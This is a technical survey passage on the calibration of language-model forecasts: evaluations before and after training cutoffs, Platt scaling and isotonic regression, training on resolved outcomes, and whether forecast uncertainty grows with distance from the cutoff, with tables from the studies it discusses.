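Tests of leading models use only tuned versions. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five such models 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the cutoffs Nel lists for all five models. Of the questions, 40% resolved yes. The models could not search.

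Nel reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 and 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, but most of that difference may come from how the models interpreted the prompt. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to only 69 questions, yet all but one of its 300 confidence figures were above 50%. It seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. When it answered "no" with 96% confidence and the event didn't happen, the scoring treated this as a 96% forecast of "yes", with a squared error of 0.92 instead of 0.0016. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, while Claude mostly followed the instruction.

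The last three columns give other figures from Nel that avoid this problem because a 5% probability of yes counts as 95% confidence in no.

| Model | Published ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 74% | 64% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 80% | 65% | 28% |
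| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 82% | 66% | 32% |

All five models were overconfident, but by less than the published ECEs suggest. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 5 percentage points for Claude and 15 for GPT-5.2. With 300 questions, the standard error of the accuracy is nearly 3 points, so Claude's overall gap could be due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 on a test of this size, roughly half of Claude's.

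Two of Nel's conclusions depend on the faulty scores. The first is that four of the five models did worse than always forecasting the base rate. The second is that extended reasoning harms calibration, which Nel infers from GPT-5.2's high ECE. Even correct scores couldn't establish the second conclusion, because the study compares different models rather than the same model with and without extended reasoning.

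### Before and after the cutoff

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured calibration separately for events before and after each model's cutoff. They turned scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026 into five kinds of question, three of which are relevant here. The first asks whether a result will appear by a given date, and the answer is always yes. The second changes a detail of the first so that the answer is no. The third is a multiple-choice question that describes a problem and asks which of four approaches will solve it.

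The calibration figures cover 500 results and three tuned models. Of these results, 123 came after GPT-5.4's cutoff, 381 after DeepSeek R1's and 286 after Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The last column shows models that could search the web for material from before the cutoff.

| Model | Question | ECE before cutoff | ECE after cutoff | ECE after cutoff, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Real result | 0.109 | 0.152 | 0.060 |
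| GPT-5.4 | Altered result | 0.338 | 0.211 | 0.461 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multiple choice | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Real result | 0.215 | 0.221 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Altered result | 0.497 | 0.564 | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Multiple choice | 0.252 | 0.332 | 0.309 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Real result | 0.401 | 0.448 | 0.426 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Altered result | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.164 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Multiple choice | 0.074 | 0.040 | 0.052 |

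Without search, the error was higher after the cutoff in seven of the nine comparisons, but the increase was under 0.05 in five of those. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, so there is little sign that calibration changed at the cutoff.

The errors on yes-or-no questions are hard to interpret because all the questions in a row have the same correct answer, "yes" for real results and "no" for altered ones. A model that leans towards "no" therefore looks overconfident on the real results and better on the altered ones, as Claude does. Searching made GPT-5.4 look much better on real results and much worse on altered ones, which would happen if the articles pushed it towards "yes". A fairer analysis would plot both kinds of question on a single curve for the probability of "yes".

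Some of the "no" answers are also doubtful. One altered question is whether a method will show that interactions between metal atoms dominate the effects of an oxide support for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. The abstract of the real paper reports this dominance but gives no particle size, so the answer counts as "no", even though the statement could still be true.

The multiple-choice questions are the closest match to the original GPT-4 test. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both tuned models, but they were well calibrated on these questions after the cutoff, which is evidence that tuning does not always ruin calibration. However, picking the most plausible of four approaches may depend more on scientific knowledge than on forecasting.

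These results describe models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments test more recent systems, but their headline figures compare bots with professional forecasters and don't measure calibration. Wilson reports that in the summer 2026 tournament, the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08 points per question. This kind of score can't show whether the larger team was worse calibrated or less able to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

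### Three things that tuning can change

Suppose a base model gives a 70% probability to each event in a group, and 70% of the events happen. Its tuned version writes 90% for the same events. At least three explanations are possible, and each needs a different test.

Tuning may have concentrated probability on the model's most probable answers. One could test this by giving the base and tuned models the same prompt and solved examples, allowing no reasoning, and comparing the probabilities they assign to the tokens "yes" and "no". Tan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on trivia, keeping the answers fixed and changing only the model that rated them. Running this kind of test on post-cutoff questions would show whether the effect extends to forecasts.

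Tuning may teach a model to write higher percentages while barely changing its token probabilities, perhaps because people prefer confident answers. To test this, researchers can have the base and tuned models write percentages in the same format and check whether these differ more between the models than the token probabilities do. Comparing written percentages with token probabilities in the tuned model alone is not enough, because they measure different things. Base models will probably need several examples with percentages from across the scale. When Yuan and colleagues asked their mostly untuned models to write a probability, most produced too few usable numbers or gave inconsistent ones.

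A tuned model may give different probabilities from its base model because the tuning data contains newer facts or because tuning improves how the model interprets the question. If the base model gives an event 70% and the tuned model gives it 90%, the 90% could then be the better forecast, and the tuned model should also be better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. To rule this out, a tester can tune the base model only on material from before its cutoff, give both versions the same news articles, and use only questions whose forecast dates fall after the cutoff.

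Differences in accuracy can also look like differences in calibration. If a model is always certain, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers. A tuned version that makes fewer mistakes will have a lower calibration error even if it is just as certain. The two versions of OLMo-7B, with accuracies of 21% and 65%, may be an example.

OLMo2 would suit all three tests because its developers have released versions from several stages of tuning. Testing every version on the same post-cutoff questions would show which stage changed the token probabilities, written numbers or knowledge.

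### Overconfidence and hedging towards 50%

Nel found that models were too confident, but the bots in the early Metaculus tournament seemed too cautious. They stayed closer to 50%, while the professionals were willing to go below 2% or above 90%. These findings are compatible, because a forecaster who knows less than an expert should give less extreme probabilities, and can still be overconfident if they aren't moderate enough. For example, if the professionals give 95% and are right 95% of the time, while the bots give 80% and are right 65% of the time, the bots are more cautious than the professionals but still overconfident.

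The method of getting a probability also affects calibration. A model that has to choose an answer and then rate its confidence will rarely give a number below 50%, so it tends to err towards overconfidence. Counting repeated answers can instead produce underconfidence, as it did for the base models that reasoned about mathematics. Averaging different forecasts also produces less extreme numbers. In Lu's test, most models were overconfident when asked directly, but two Claude models hedged towards 50% when asked for a story.

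A single model's calibration also depends on the type of question. In the full results from Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.033 on multiple-choice questions after its cutoff, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.022. On yes-or-no questions, all six models in the study were overconfident, with ECEs of 0.16 to 0.31.

One model can also make both errors on the same set of questions. Combining the ten groups in Nel's data for Claude Opus 4.5 into five gives this curve for the probability of "yes":

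| Range | Forecasts | Average forecast | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

Claude's forecasts were too extreme at both ends of the curve. In the middle, events with an average forecast of 50% happened only 34% of the time, which is close to the 40% base rate for the whole set. Claude may have answered 50% when it had no idea, although the base rate would have been a better answer. All three gaps between forecasts and outcomes are at least 2.5 standard errors if the questions are independent. Pulling every forecast towards 50% would reduce the errors at the ends but not the one in the middle.

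## Correcting miscalibration by rescaling and by training on outcomes

Events to which Claude Opus 4.5 assigned a 91% probability happened only 69% of the time. A user can correct such overconfidence without changing the model, by replacing each forecast with a better-calibrated number. A developer who can change the model's weights can also train it on questions with known outcomes and reward it for good probabilities.

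### Rescaling the log-odds

The usual correction is *Platt scaling*. It multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a slope *a* and adds a shift *b*:

ln(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = *a* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*

Here *p* is the original forecast and *p*′ is the corrected one. A slope of 1.5 with no shift raises the log-odds of a 70% forecast from 0.85 to 1.27, which is a probability of about 78%, and lowers a 30% forecast to about 22%. A slope above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which helps if the model is underconfident, while a slope below 1 helps if it is overconfident. The shift moves every forecast in the same direction, which corrects a lean towards "yes" or "no".

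Claude's forecasts on Nel's Kalshi questions need both. A slope of 0.5 and a shift of −0.3 roughly fit them:

| Average forecast | After rescaling | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 33% | 34% |
| 50% | 43% | 34% |
| 69% | 52% | 64% |
| 91% | 70% | 69% |

Both ends are now almost right and the middle is better, but the fourth group is worse than before, because two parameters can't fit every bend in a curve. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible, but it also fits more of the noise when there are few questions. It merges neighbouring forecasts into groups, as Dimitriadis and colleagues do for reliability curves, then replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its group.

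Platt scaling can remove miscalibration, but with a positive slope it never changes the ranking of forecasts, so it can't make a model better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

The developer chooses *a* and *b* to minimise the log loss on settled questions, and should then test them on later ones. Testing on the same questions would make the correction look better than it is, because *a* and *b* are partly fitted to chance outcomes. Splitting one period's questions at random does not fully solve this problem. If a war produces many yes answers in both halves, the fitted shift will include the war's effect and the test will seem to confirm it. The sample also needs to be large. For 300 questions like Nel's, the standard error of the slope is about 0.1 even if the questions are independent, so if the fitted slope is 0.5, the true value could easily be 0.4 or 0.6.

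### What rescaling added to two forecasting systems

AIA Forecaster multiplies its log-odds by √3 (about 1.73), with no shift. Alur and colleagues took this value from earlier work on combining forecasts to avoid overfitting their own benchmarks. They found that their models hedged. For example, OpenAI's o3 estimated that a swimming record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but lowered its forecast for the month from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Rescaling raises that 97% to 99.8%.

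On ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the plain average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140, and rescaling improved it to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues also fitted corrections to data, either to the other questions in the same test or to the older dataset by Halawi and colleagues:

| Correction | Fitted on the same test | Fitted on the older dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
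| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling kept about half of its gain when it was fitted to the older dataset. The gain from the fixed slope is slightly uncertain because the rescaled score, 0.1076, is also the published score of the complete system, in which a supervising model first resolves disagreements among the ten forecasts. That step scored 0.1125 by itself, so if the rescaled score already includes it, rescaling contributed 0.005 instead of 0.006.

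Alur and colleagues suspect that tuning on human preferences causes the hedging. Averaging forecasts may also contribute, because it makes them less extreme. The median forecasts of human superforecasters improved most with a slope of 1.72, so human forecasts can need a steeper slope too. But a slope that suits one system can harm another. With a slope of √3, Claude's 91% forecasts on Kalshi would become 98%, though only 69% of those events happened.

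BLF fits its correction to data, using one slope and one shift for all questions plus an extra shift for each source, such as Polymarket or Wikipedia. A penalty on the square of each extra shift keeps it small unless the data clearly support a larger one. The extra shifts matter because sources have very different base rates. ForecastBench's vaccine questions, for example, almost never resolve yes, and a single correction fitted to all sources can pull good forecasts near 0% towards 50%.

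The table shows how each correction changed the Brier Index (higher is better) on 791 outcomes. All four versions use Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Hints" are market prices and historical base rates.

| Version | Uncorrected | One correction for all | Extra shift per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF, no hints | 69.4 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| BLF with hints | 73.4 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Model alone, no hints | 63.8 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
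| Model alone with hints | 65.3 | 65.1 | 68.0 |

The abstract describes the gain from calibration as significant, but the full system's gain of 0.4 points is not statistically significant. The model alone had a statistically significant gain of 2.7 points, but much of this reversed a loss caused by hints that the model could not check without search tools. The hints had lowered its score on dataset questions from 59.8 to 51.9, and the correction raised it to 56.9. Murphy fitted each correction on all the questions except the one being corrected. All the forecasts were made on two dates, two weeks apart, so this does not test whether the correction would work in a later period.

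### Using the spread of human forecasts

Platt scaling gives every 70% forecast the same correction, whatever the question. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to take a question and another model's forecast and produce a corrected forecast. Two questions with the same original forecast can get different corrections, so this method can change how forecasts rank relative to each other.

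The *Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator* produces a distribution over possible probabilities, built from beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the width shows how uncertain the calibrator is about it. The calibrator can't learn the width from a question's outcome, because the log loss depends only on the mean. For example, Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) get the same log loss because both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 20 and 7 percentage points. The calibrator therefore also learns to match the spread of human forecasts on each training question. This spread is the disagreement among forecasters for Metaculus questions and the movement of the price over time, a looser substitute, for Polymarket questions.

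Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved before April 2025, and fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on questions from April to July. They tested all three on 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.104 without correction, 0.034 with Platt scaling and 0.027 with the calibrator. The corresponding Brier scores were 0.146, 0.129 and 0.125, so Platt scaling, which fits only two parameters, produced most of the improvement.

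Adding the human forecasts to the training helped mainly with ranking, which improved for all four models in the main results, while calibration error fell for only two. The calibrator also seems to rely heavily on how often each kind of question resolves yes. When given only the question, without a forecast, it had a Brier score of 0.140, better than Claude's uncorrected 0.146.

### Rewarding a model for good forecasts

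Training on outcomes is a form of reinforcement learning with four steps:

1. Write questions about events after the model's cutoff, usually from news reports.
2. Have the model answer each question several times, with or without articles from before the forecast date.
3. Score each answer against the outcome with a proper scoring rule, and adjust the weights so that answers with above-average scores for their question become more likely.
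4. Test the model on questions from a later period.

This training requires no examples of good reasoning, only outcomes. Unlike ordinary tuning on human preferences, it penalises overconfidence directly.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 52,000 short-answer questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The short-answer questions came from articles published up to April 2025 in *Forbes*, CNN, the *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and *The Irish Times*, and had passed the strict filtering described earlier. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model's forecasts worse, while training on 10,000 fully filtered ones improved them.

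The model searched a frozen archive of about a million news articles for background. It received up to five passages per question, all published at least a month before the question resolved.

The reward had to encourage both good answers and accurate probabilities. Rewarding right answers alone made calibration poor. If the model gives its answer a probability *q*, a reward based on the Brier score is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *c* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *c*, where it equals *c*². On a hard question where the best guess has a 5% chance, this is only 0.0025, barely more than the zero reward for setting *q* to 0. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The researchers therefore added one point for every right answer. This raises the expected reward for the 5% guess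 to 0.0525 without changing the best value of *q*, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

The final test used 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from five other news outlets. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size, and was significantly better calibrated than Qwen3-8B. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on the academic tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, none of which involve forecasting. Consistency improved by 15% on average across ten kinds of check, but OpenForecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite became less consistent, with violations up by 46% on one measure.

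In a later test by Dai and colleagues, Platt scaling reduced calibration error almost as much as training did. On their yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.164, which Platt scaling lowered to 0.094. OpenForecaster, the trained model, had an ECE of 0.084 but a slightly worse Brier score than the rescaled Qwen3-8B (0.157 compared with 0.151). Training took about 1,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, whereas Platt scaling takes seconds. However, training also improved the model's ranking of events by likelihood, which Platt scaling can't do. Rescaling OpenForecaster's forecasts improved its Brier score to 0.141.

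### Forecasting supply-chain disruptions

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on a much narrower task. For each question, the model received recent news and the current level of a disruption index for a country or product, and estimated the probability that the index would rise in the next month by more than one standard deviation of its usual monthly changes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. They trained the model on 4,972 questions from January 2022 to September 2025 and tested it on 452 from the following four months.

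| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, before training | 0.143 | 0.174 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, after training | 0.079 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 |
| Training-period base rate | 0.095 | 0.045 |

The last ECE is not in the paper but follows from its figures. Disruptions occurred in 14.9% of training cases and 10.4% of test cases, so always forecasting 14.9% gives an ECE of 0.045, lower than the trained model's 0.053. The trained model's improvement from 0.174 could therefore come largely from learning that disruptions are rare. The Brier score is better evidence of forecasting skill, as is the finding that disruptions followed 35% of the model's top tenth of forecasts after training, compared with 13% before. Still, the test covers only four months, and a single trade shock could affect many of the 25 countries and 88 products at once.

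### Newer knowledge or better judgement

Training on outcomes also teaches a model what happened. Qwen3 has no published cutoff, but when asked for one it usually answers October 2023 or June 2024, and it tends to treat 2024 as the future. OpenForecaster's training questions resolved between January 2024 and April 2025, and nearly half of the answers in the dataset are people's names. A model that has learned who took office in March 2025 has an advantage on questions about that government in June. Training may therefore have moved OpenForecaster's effective cutoff forward by about a year, which would shorten its information gap in the test. A forecast made in May 2025 can legitimately use this knowledge, but it makes the comparison with the model without this training an unfair test of judgement.

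Reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach facts, because it can only reinforce an answer that the model has guessed. But OpenForecaster answered each question eight times on each of five passes through the data, or 40 times in total. An answer with a 2% chance per attempt would have a 55% chance of coming up at least once, and news passages that mention the right name raise the chance.

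Repeated training on the same questions can also damage calibration. Once the model has learned an answer, it is rewarded for being nearly certain, even though no forecaster could have justified that certainty before the event. Mixing dates can have a similar effect, because a question from April may reveal the answer to one from January. The researchers found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order, which suggests that the effect of mixing dates was small.

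The better calibration on science questions is evidence that the model learned more than recent news. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same events, one by rewarding its forecasts and the other by having it read plain reports of the outcomes. If the first copy forecasts later events better, newer facts alone cannot explain its advantage. The supply-chain study has a related weakness. About two thirds of its training months precede GPT-OSS-120B's declared cutoff in mid-2024, so for those months the model may have been rewarded for remembering outcomes more than for forecasting them.

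### Whether a correction carries over to new questions

Dai and colleagues also tested the corrections, without refitting them, on 3,208 Kalshi questions that resolved after August 2025. The table compares calibration errors on the two test sets. The outcome-trained version of Qwen3-32B comes from *Future-as-Label*, and the outcome-trained version of Qwen3-8B is OpenForecaster.

| Model and correction | ECE, Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE, Kalshi |
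|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, uncorrected | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Training on outcomes | 0.046 | 0.159 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B, uncorrected | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.094 | 0.146 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.054 | 0.152 |
| Training on outcomes | 0.084 | 0.093 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.050 | 0.061 |

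Every correction still improved calibration months later on the platforms it was developed on. But on Kalshi, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and one of the two training runs all made calibration worse. Dai and colleagues' version of Platt scaling multiplies the probability instead of its log-odds, so the standard version might have done better. That choice doesn't explain the result for isotonic regression, which doesn't depend on it.

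A different base rate is a likely cause. If the share of yes answers changes from *f* to *f*′ while the model separates likely from unlikely events as well as before, the log-odds of every corrected forecast need an additional shift of

ln(*f*′/(1 − *f*′)) − ln(*f*/(1 − *f*))

If the base rate changes from 20% to 40%, the shift is 0.98 in log-odds, which turns a corrected forecast of 50% into 73%. A user who knows the usual base rate of the new source can apply this shift in advance, but nobody knows the base rate of a future period for certain.

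*CHAIN* describes miscalibration that also varies by subject and question format, and adjusts how a system weighs its evidence instead of applying one correction at the end. In the OpenForecaster experiments, training only on short-answer questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus, and training only on yes-or-no questions barely improved short answers, so the final model was trained on both.

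Anyone applying a correction to a new source should keep the original forecasts and score both versions once every question in the first cohort has resolved. If the corrected forecasts do worse, the user can refit the correction on that cohort and test it on the next.

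## Checking that uncertainty grows with distance from the cutoff

A calibration correction that works in the first months after a training cutoff may fail later, because the model's knowledge becomes more out of date. A model whose training text ends in January 2026 should usually make less confident forecasts about events in 2028 than about events in March 2026. If it gives its forecasts 90% probability in both cases, it is probably overconfident about the later events. But the right level of confidence depends on the question, and for some questions the best forecast becomes more certain as the date gets further from the cutoff.

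### What the best forecast would do

The usual measure of a forecast's uncertainty is its *entropy*. For a yes-or-no forecast *p*, it is

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero for forecasts of 0% and 100% and highest, at 0.69, for a forecast of 50%. It is also the log score a forecaster should expect if the forecast probability is correct.

The theory is simplest for a *stationary* process, one whose statistical pattern stays the same over time. Let *Y*<sub>t+h</sub> be the outcome *h* steps after time *t*, and let *I*<sub>t</sub> be everything observed up to *t*. On average,

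H(*Y*<sub>t+h</sub> | *I*<sub>t</sub>) ≤ H(*Y*<sub>t+h+1</sub> | *I*<sub>t</sub>) ≤ H(*Y*)

The first inequality holds because forecasting one step further ahead is like forecasting the original distance without the latest observation, and losing an observation can't reduce uncertainty on average. The last term is the uncertainty of a forecast based only on the long-run base rate. The best forecast's uncertainty never exceeds that level, and approaches it as distance grows if today's information eventually becomes useless.

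In *On the Limits of Prediction*, Catt (2026) splits a forecaster's expected log score into the entropy of the best possible forecast and a penalty for deviating from that forecast. A better model can reduce only the penalty. Catt also points out that predictability can rise again at longer horizons. For example, December's sales may reveal more about next December than about next June. For a stationary process, this can happen only if the forecaster sees just part of the history, such as the latest month.

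The inequality describes an average over starting points. For example, an invented country is in recession in 10% of quarters. A recession has a 55% chance of continuing into the next quarter, and a quarter without a recession has a 5% chance of being followed by one.

| Quarters ahead | Chance of recession if in one now | Entropy | Chance if not in one now | Entropy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
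| 1 | 55% | 0.69 | 5% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.63 | 8% | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.52 | 9% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Far future | 10% | 0.33 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

During a recession, the best forecast of whether a future quarter will be in recession becomes more certain with distance, because the probability falls from about even odds to a low base rate. Uncertainty still rises with distance on average, because most quarters are not recessions.

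### Why "less certain later" is too simple

Suppose an office has a 20% chance of changing hands each year, and nobody who leaves it returns. The chance that today's holder is still there falls by a fifth each year.

| Years ahead | Still in office | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.34 |

Uncertainty about whether the current holder is still in office peaks at about three years and then falls, because the holder has almost certainly left after ten years. The inequality doesn't apply here, since the process starts from a known holder and the answer stays "no" after that person leaves. Uncertainty about who will hold the office can keep growing as the number of possible successors increases.

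The probability that an event happens by a deadline rises as the deadline gets later. An event with a 20% chance each year has a 36% chance of happening within two years and an 89% chance within ten. Entropy falls as the probability climbs past 50%. Forecasting platforms have many questions of this kind, so falling entropy at long distances is not in itself a fault.

For other questions, uncertainty should not grow with distance from the cutoff. If large earthquakes (ignoring aftershocks) strike a region at a constant rate, with a 10% chance in any month, the right forecast is 10% for both next month and a month five years away. A model would be wrong to move towards 50% for the later month.

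### Varying one distance at a time

The information gap and the forecast horizon can both make a model less certain, but they need different tests. For a given model and event, the two add up to the time from the training cutoff to the event. Moving the forecast date closer to the event therefore shortens the horizon and lengthens the gap by the same amount. Yang and colleagues found that Brier scores tended to improve as resolution approached. Their models received current information, so this mostly reflects the shorter horizon. A model without current information has only its training data to use, whatever the forecast date, so only the total time from cutoff to event matters.

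To test the information gap, researchers can give the same questions, with the same forecast date and deadlines, to models that differ only in their cutoffs. *Mind the Gap* (2021) used this design for ordinary text. It trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, moving the training period back six months at a time, as far as September 2012, and tested them all on text from 2018 and 2019. Outdated models still did worse at predicting the text when the gap was longer than two years. The yearly versions of DatedGPT or PIT-4B would allow the same test for events, for example by having every version from 2014 to 2024 forecast the same events in early 2025.

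Another way to check this is to keep the model and the question fixed and vary how recent the news given to the model is. Dai and colleagues did this in *Are LLMs Prescient?* by ending a news archive at different dates. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, answered yes-or-no questions more accurately when the archive ended closer to the resolution date, and its accuracy dropped noticeably just after each archive's end. This measures how much of the accuracy lost after the training cutoff can be recovered by providing newer articles.

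A tester can measure the effect of the forecast horizon by changing the deadline while keeping the model, forecast date and question template fixed. Karger and colleagues do this in ForecastBench, where each dataset question has up to eight deadlines. Each deadline needs its own base rate because, for example, a share price is more likely to have risen after ten years than after a week.

Comparing short questions with long ones is not a reliable way to test whether uncertainty grows with distance, because people ask different things about the near and distant future. In niplav's analysis of human forecasts, those made long before resolution were generally less accurate than later ones, but questions that stayed open longer had slightly better scores on average. The correlations for the second result were close to zero (−0.01 on Metaculus and −0.05 on PredictionBook, a site for recording predictions).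 A tester who looked only at that result might conclude that distance makes forecasting easier.

### The first direct test

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model's uncertainty grows faster for facts that change more often. They took T5, a Google model that fills in blanks in text, and trained it further on an equal number of news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. They trained one version, *Temporal*, with the year written before each example, as in "year: 2014", and another, *Uniform*, on the same articles without the years. The baseline was a version of T5 trained to fill in names and dates in Wikipedia text and then tuned on a small set of questions about changing facts.

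The researchers wrote 86 queries about the future and sorted them into three groups by how often the answer changes. Some answers change often, such as where an annual awards show takes place, some change rarely, such as the city an athlete plays in, and some practically never change, such as the location of the Space Needle. Every answer was one of the 200 largest US cities or one of 249 countries, so the researchers could calculate the entropy of each model's probabilities over a fixed list.

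The baseline's entropy was low and flat across all years, whether the facts change often, rarely or never. For both news-trained models, entropy rose with distance from the cutoff and was highest for facts that change often and lowest for facts that never change. The Temporal model's entropy for facts that change rarely or never stayed roughly constant until 2022 and then began to rise, although it should have stayed low much longer for landmarks.

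A second experiment used questions that the models had answered correctly for 2018, such as which team a player belonged to. Dhingra and colleagues varied the year in the question from 2019 to 2029 and measured the probability of the 2018 answer. For every model, this probability fell as the year got later. With the Temporal model, it fell faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had not. This is sensible, because a player who has moved before is more likely to move again.

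These experiments show that the models' uncertainty varied roughly as it should, but they don't measure calibration, because the researchers had no outcomes for the 86 queries. A model could rank the three groups correctly by uncertainty and still be far too confident about all of them. The claim that the baseline was confidently wrong is based on its low entropy on these queries and its low accuracy on separate questions about 2019 and 2020. On those questions, it scored 15.3 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 19.8 for Uniform and 22.2 for Temporal. None of the models predicted facts that changed after 2018, and the Temporal model did better because it kept giving answers that were still true.

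Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the 86 queries themselves and that the sample is small and probably biased. Entropy also depends on how many answers are possible, and there are more countries than cities with a professional football team. Many of the years in the queries have since passed, so researchers could now score the same probabilities against outcomes.

### What later studies measured

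*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested a similar idea on past facts. It placed statements in different years and measured the probability that 18 models assigned to them. The probability was highest for years in which the fact was true and fell gradually with distance from that period. The five best models gave correct dates a higher probability than incorrect ones 72% to 83% of the time. This is evidence that language models have a graded representation of when facts hold, but their training text may have covered the end of those periods.

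Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, measured how well models predicted new text in the months after their release. BBC news became harder to predict over time, while new Wikipedia text did not. In a sample, 98% of the Wikipedia text was about history, whereas 92% of the BBC text was about recent events. Scientific papers became much easier to predict around March 2024, possibly because more people were writing them with ChatGPT. The difficulty of new text can therefore change for reasons unrelated to a model's knowledge of the world. Zhu and colleagues also found that accuracy on questions about future events fell after release, and fell faster for newer, stronger versions within a model series. They did not measure whether confidence fell too.

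Some recent studies found no decline in performance after the cutoff. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) tested how well five open models ranked drug targets, using clinical trials as the outcome. Without retrieved documents, the chance that a model ranked a true target above a false one was 0.7 percentage points lower after its cutoff, with a 95% interval from 3.5 points lower to 2.1 points higher. Leaving out the first year after each cutoff made no significant difference. This may be because the biology behind drug targets changes more slowly than politics or prices. The study measured ranking, so calibration could have worsened without affecting the result.

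Li and colleagues moved the start of their post-cutoff sample for Claude Opus from 0 to 360 days after the cutoff, and the Brier score stayed between 0.180 and 0.195. This is only weak evidence that distance has no effect, because every sample still included the most distant questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse scores by time since the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found that most models scored better on the earlier half of their post-cutoff questions, which suggests that distance does matter.

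Opus's miscalibration fell from 0.023 before the cutoff to 0.012 after it, even though its discrimination got worse, which hints at the desired behaviour. The average correlation between the models' errors also rose, from 0.42 before the cutoff to 0.62 after it. Li and colleagues attribute this to a shared tendency to hedge towards the base rate, which is what a forecaster with less information should do. The correlation could also have risen because the same surprising events led to errors in every model.

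Long-range forecasts can also be overconfident because of how a model produces them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) studied models that forecast series of numbers. To forecast far ahead, many of them predict a short stretch, treat that prediction as fact, and then predict the next stretch. This leaves out the uncertainty from earlier steps, and models that worked this way were consistently overconfident at long range. A language model that writes out a scenario year by year before giving a probability could make the same mistake, though the study did not test language models. The method of eliciting probabilities may also matter more at long range, since Chen and colleagues found that LEAP's advantage over ordinary prompting grew with the forecast horizon.

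### Falling accuracy on news questions

*Are LLMs Prescient?* shows the clearest decline. Dai and colleagues tested eight models on their news-generated questions. Between January 2020 and December 2024, the models' average accuracy without access to news fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on questions with four options. The table shows the four-option results for four of the models.

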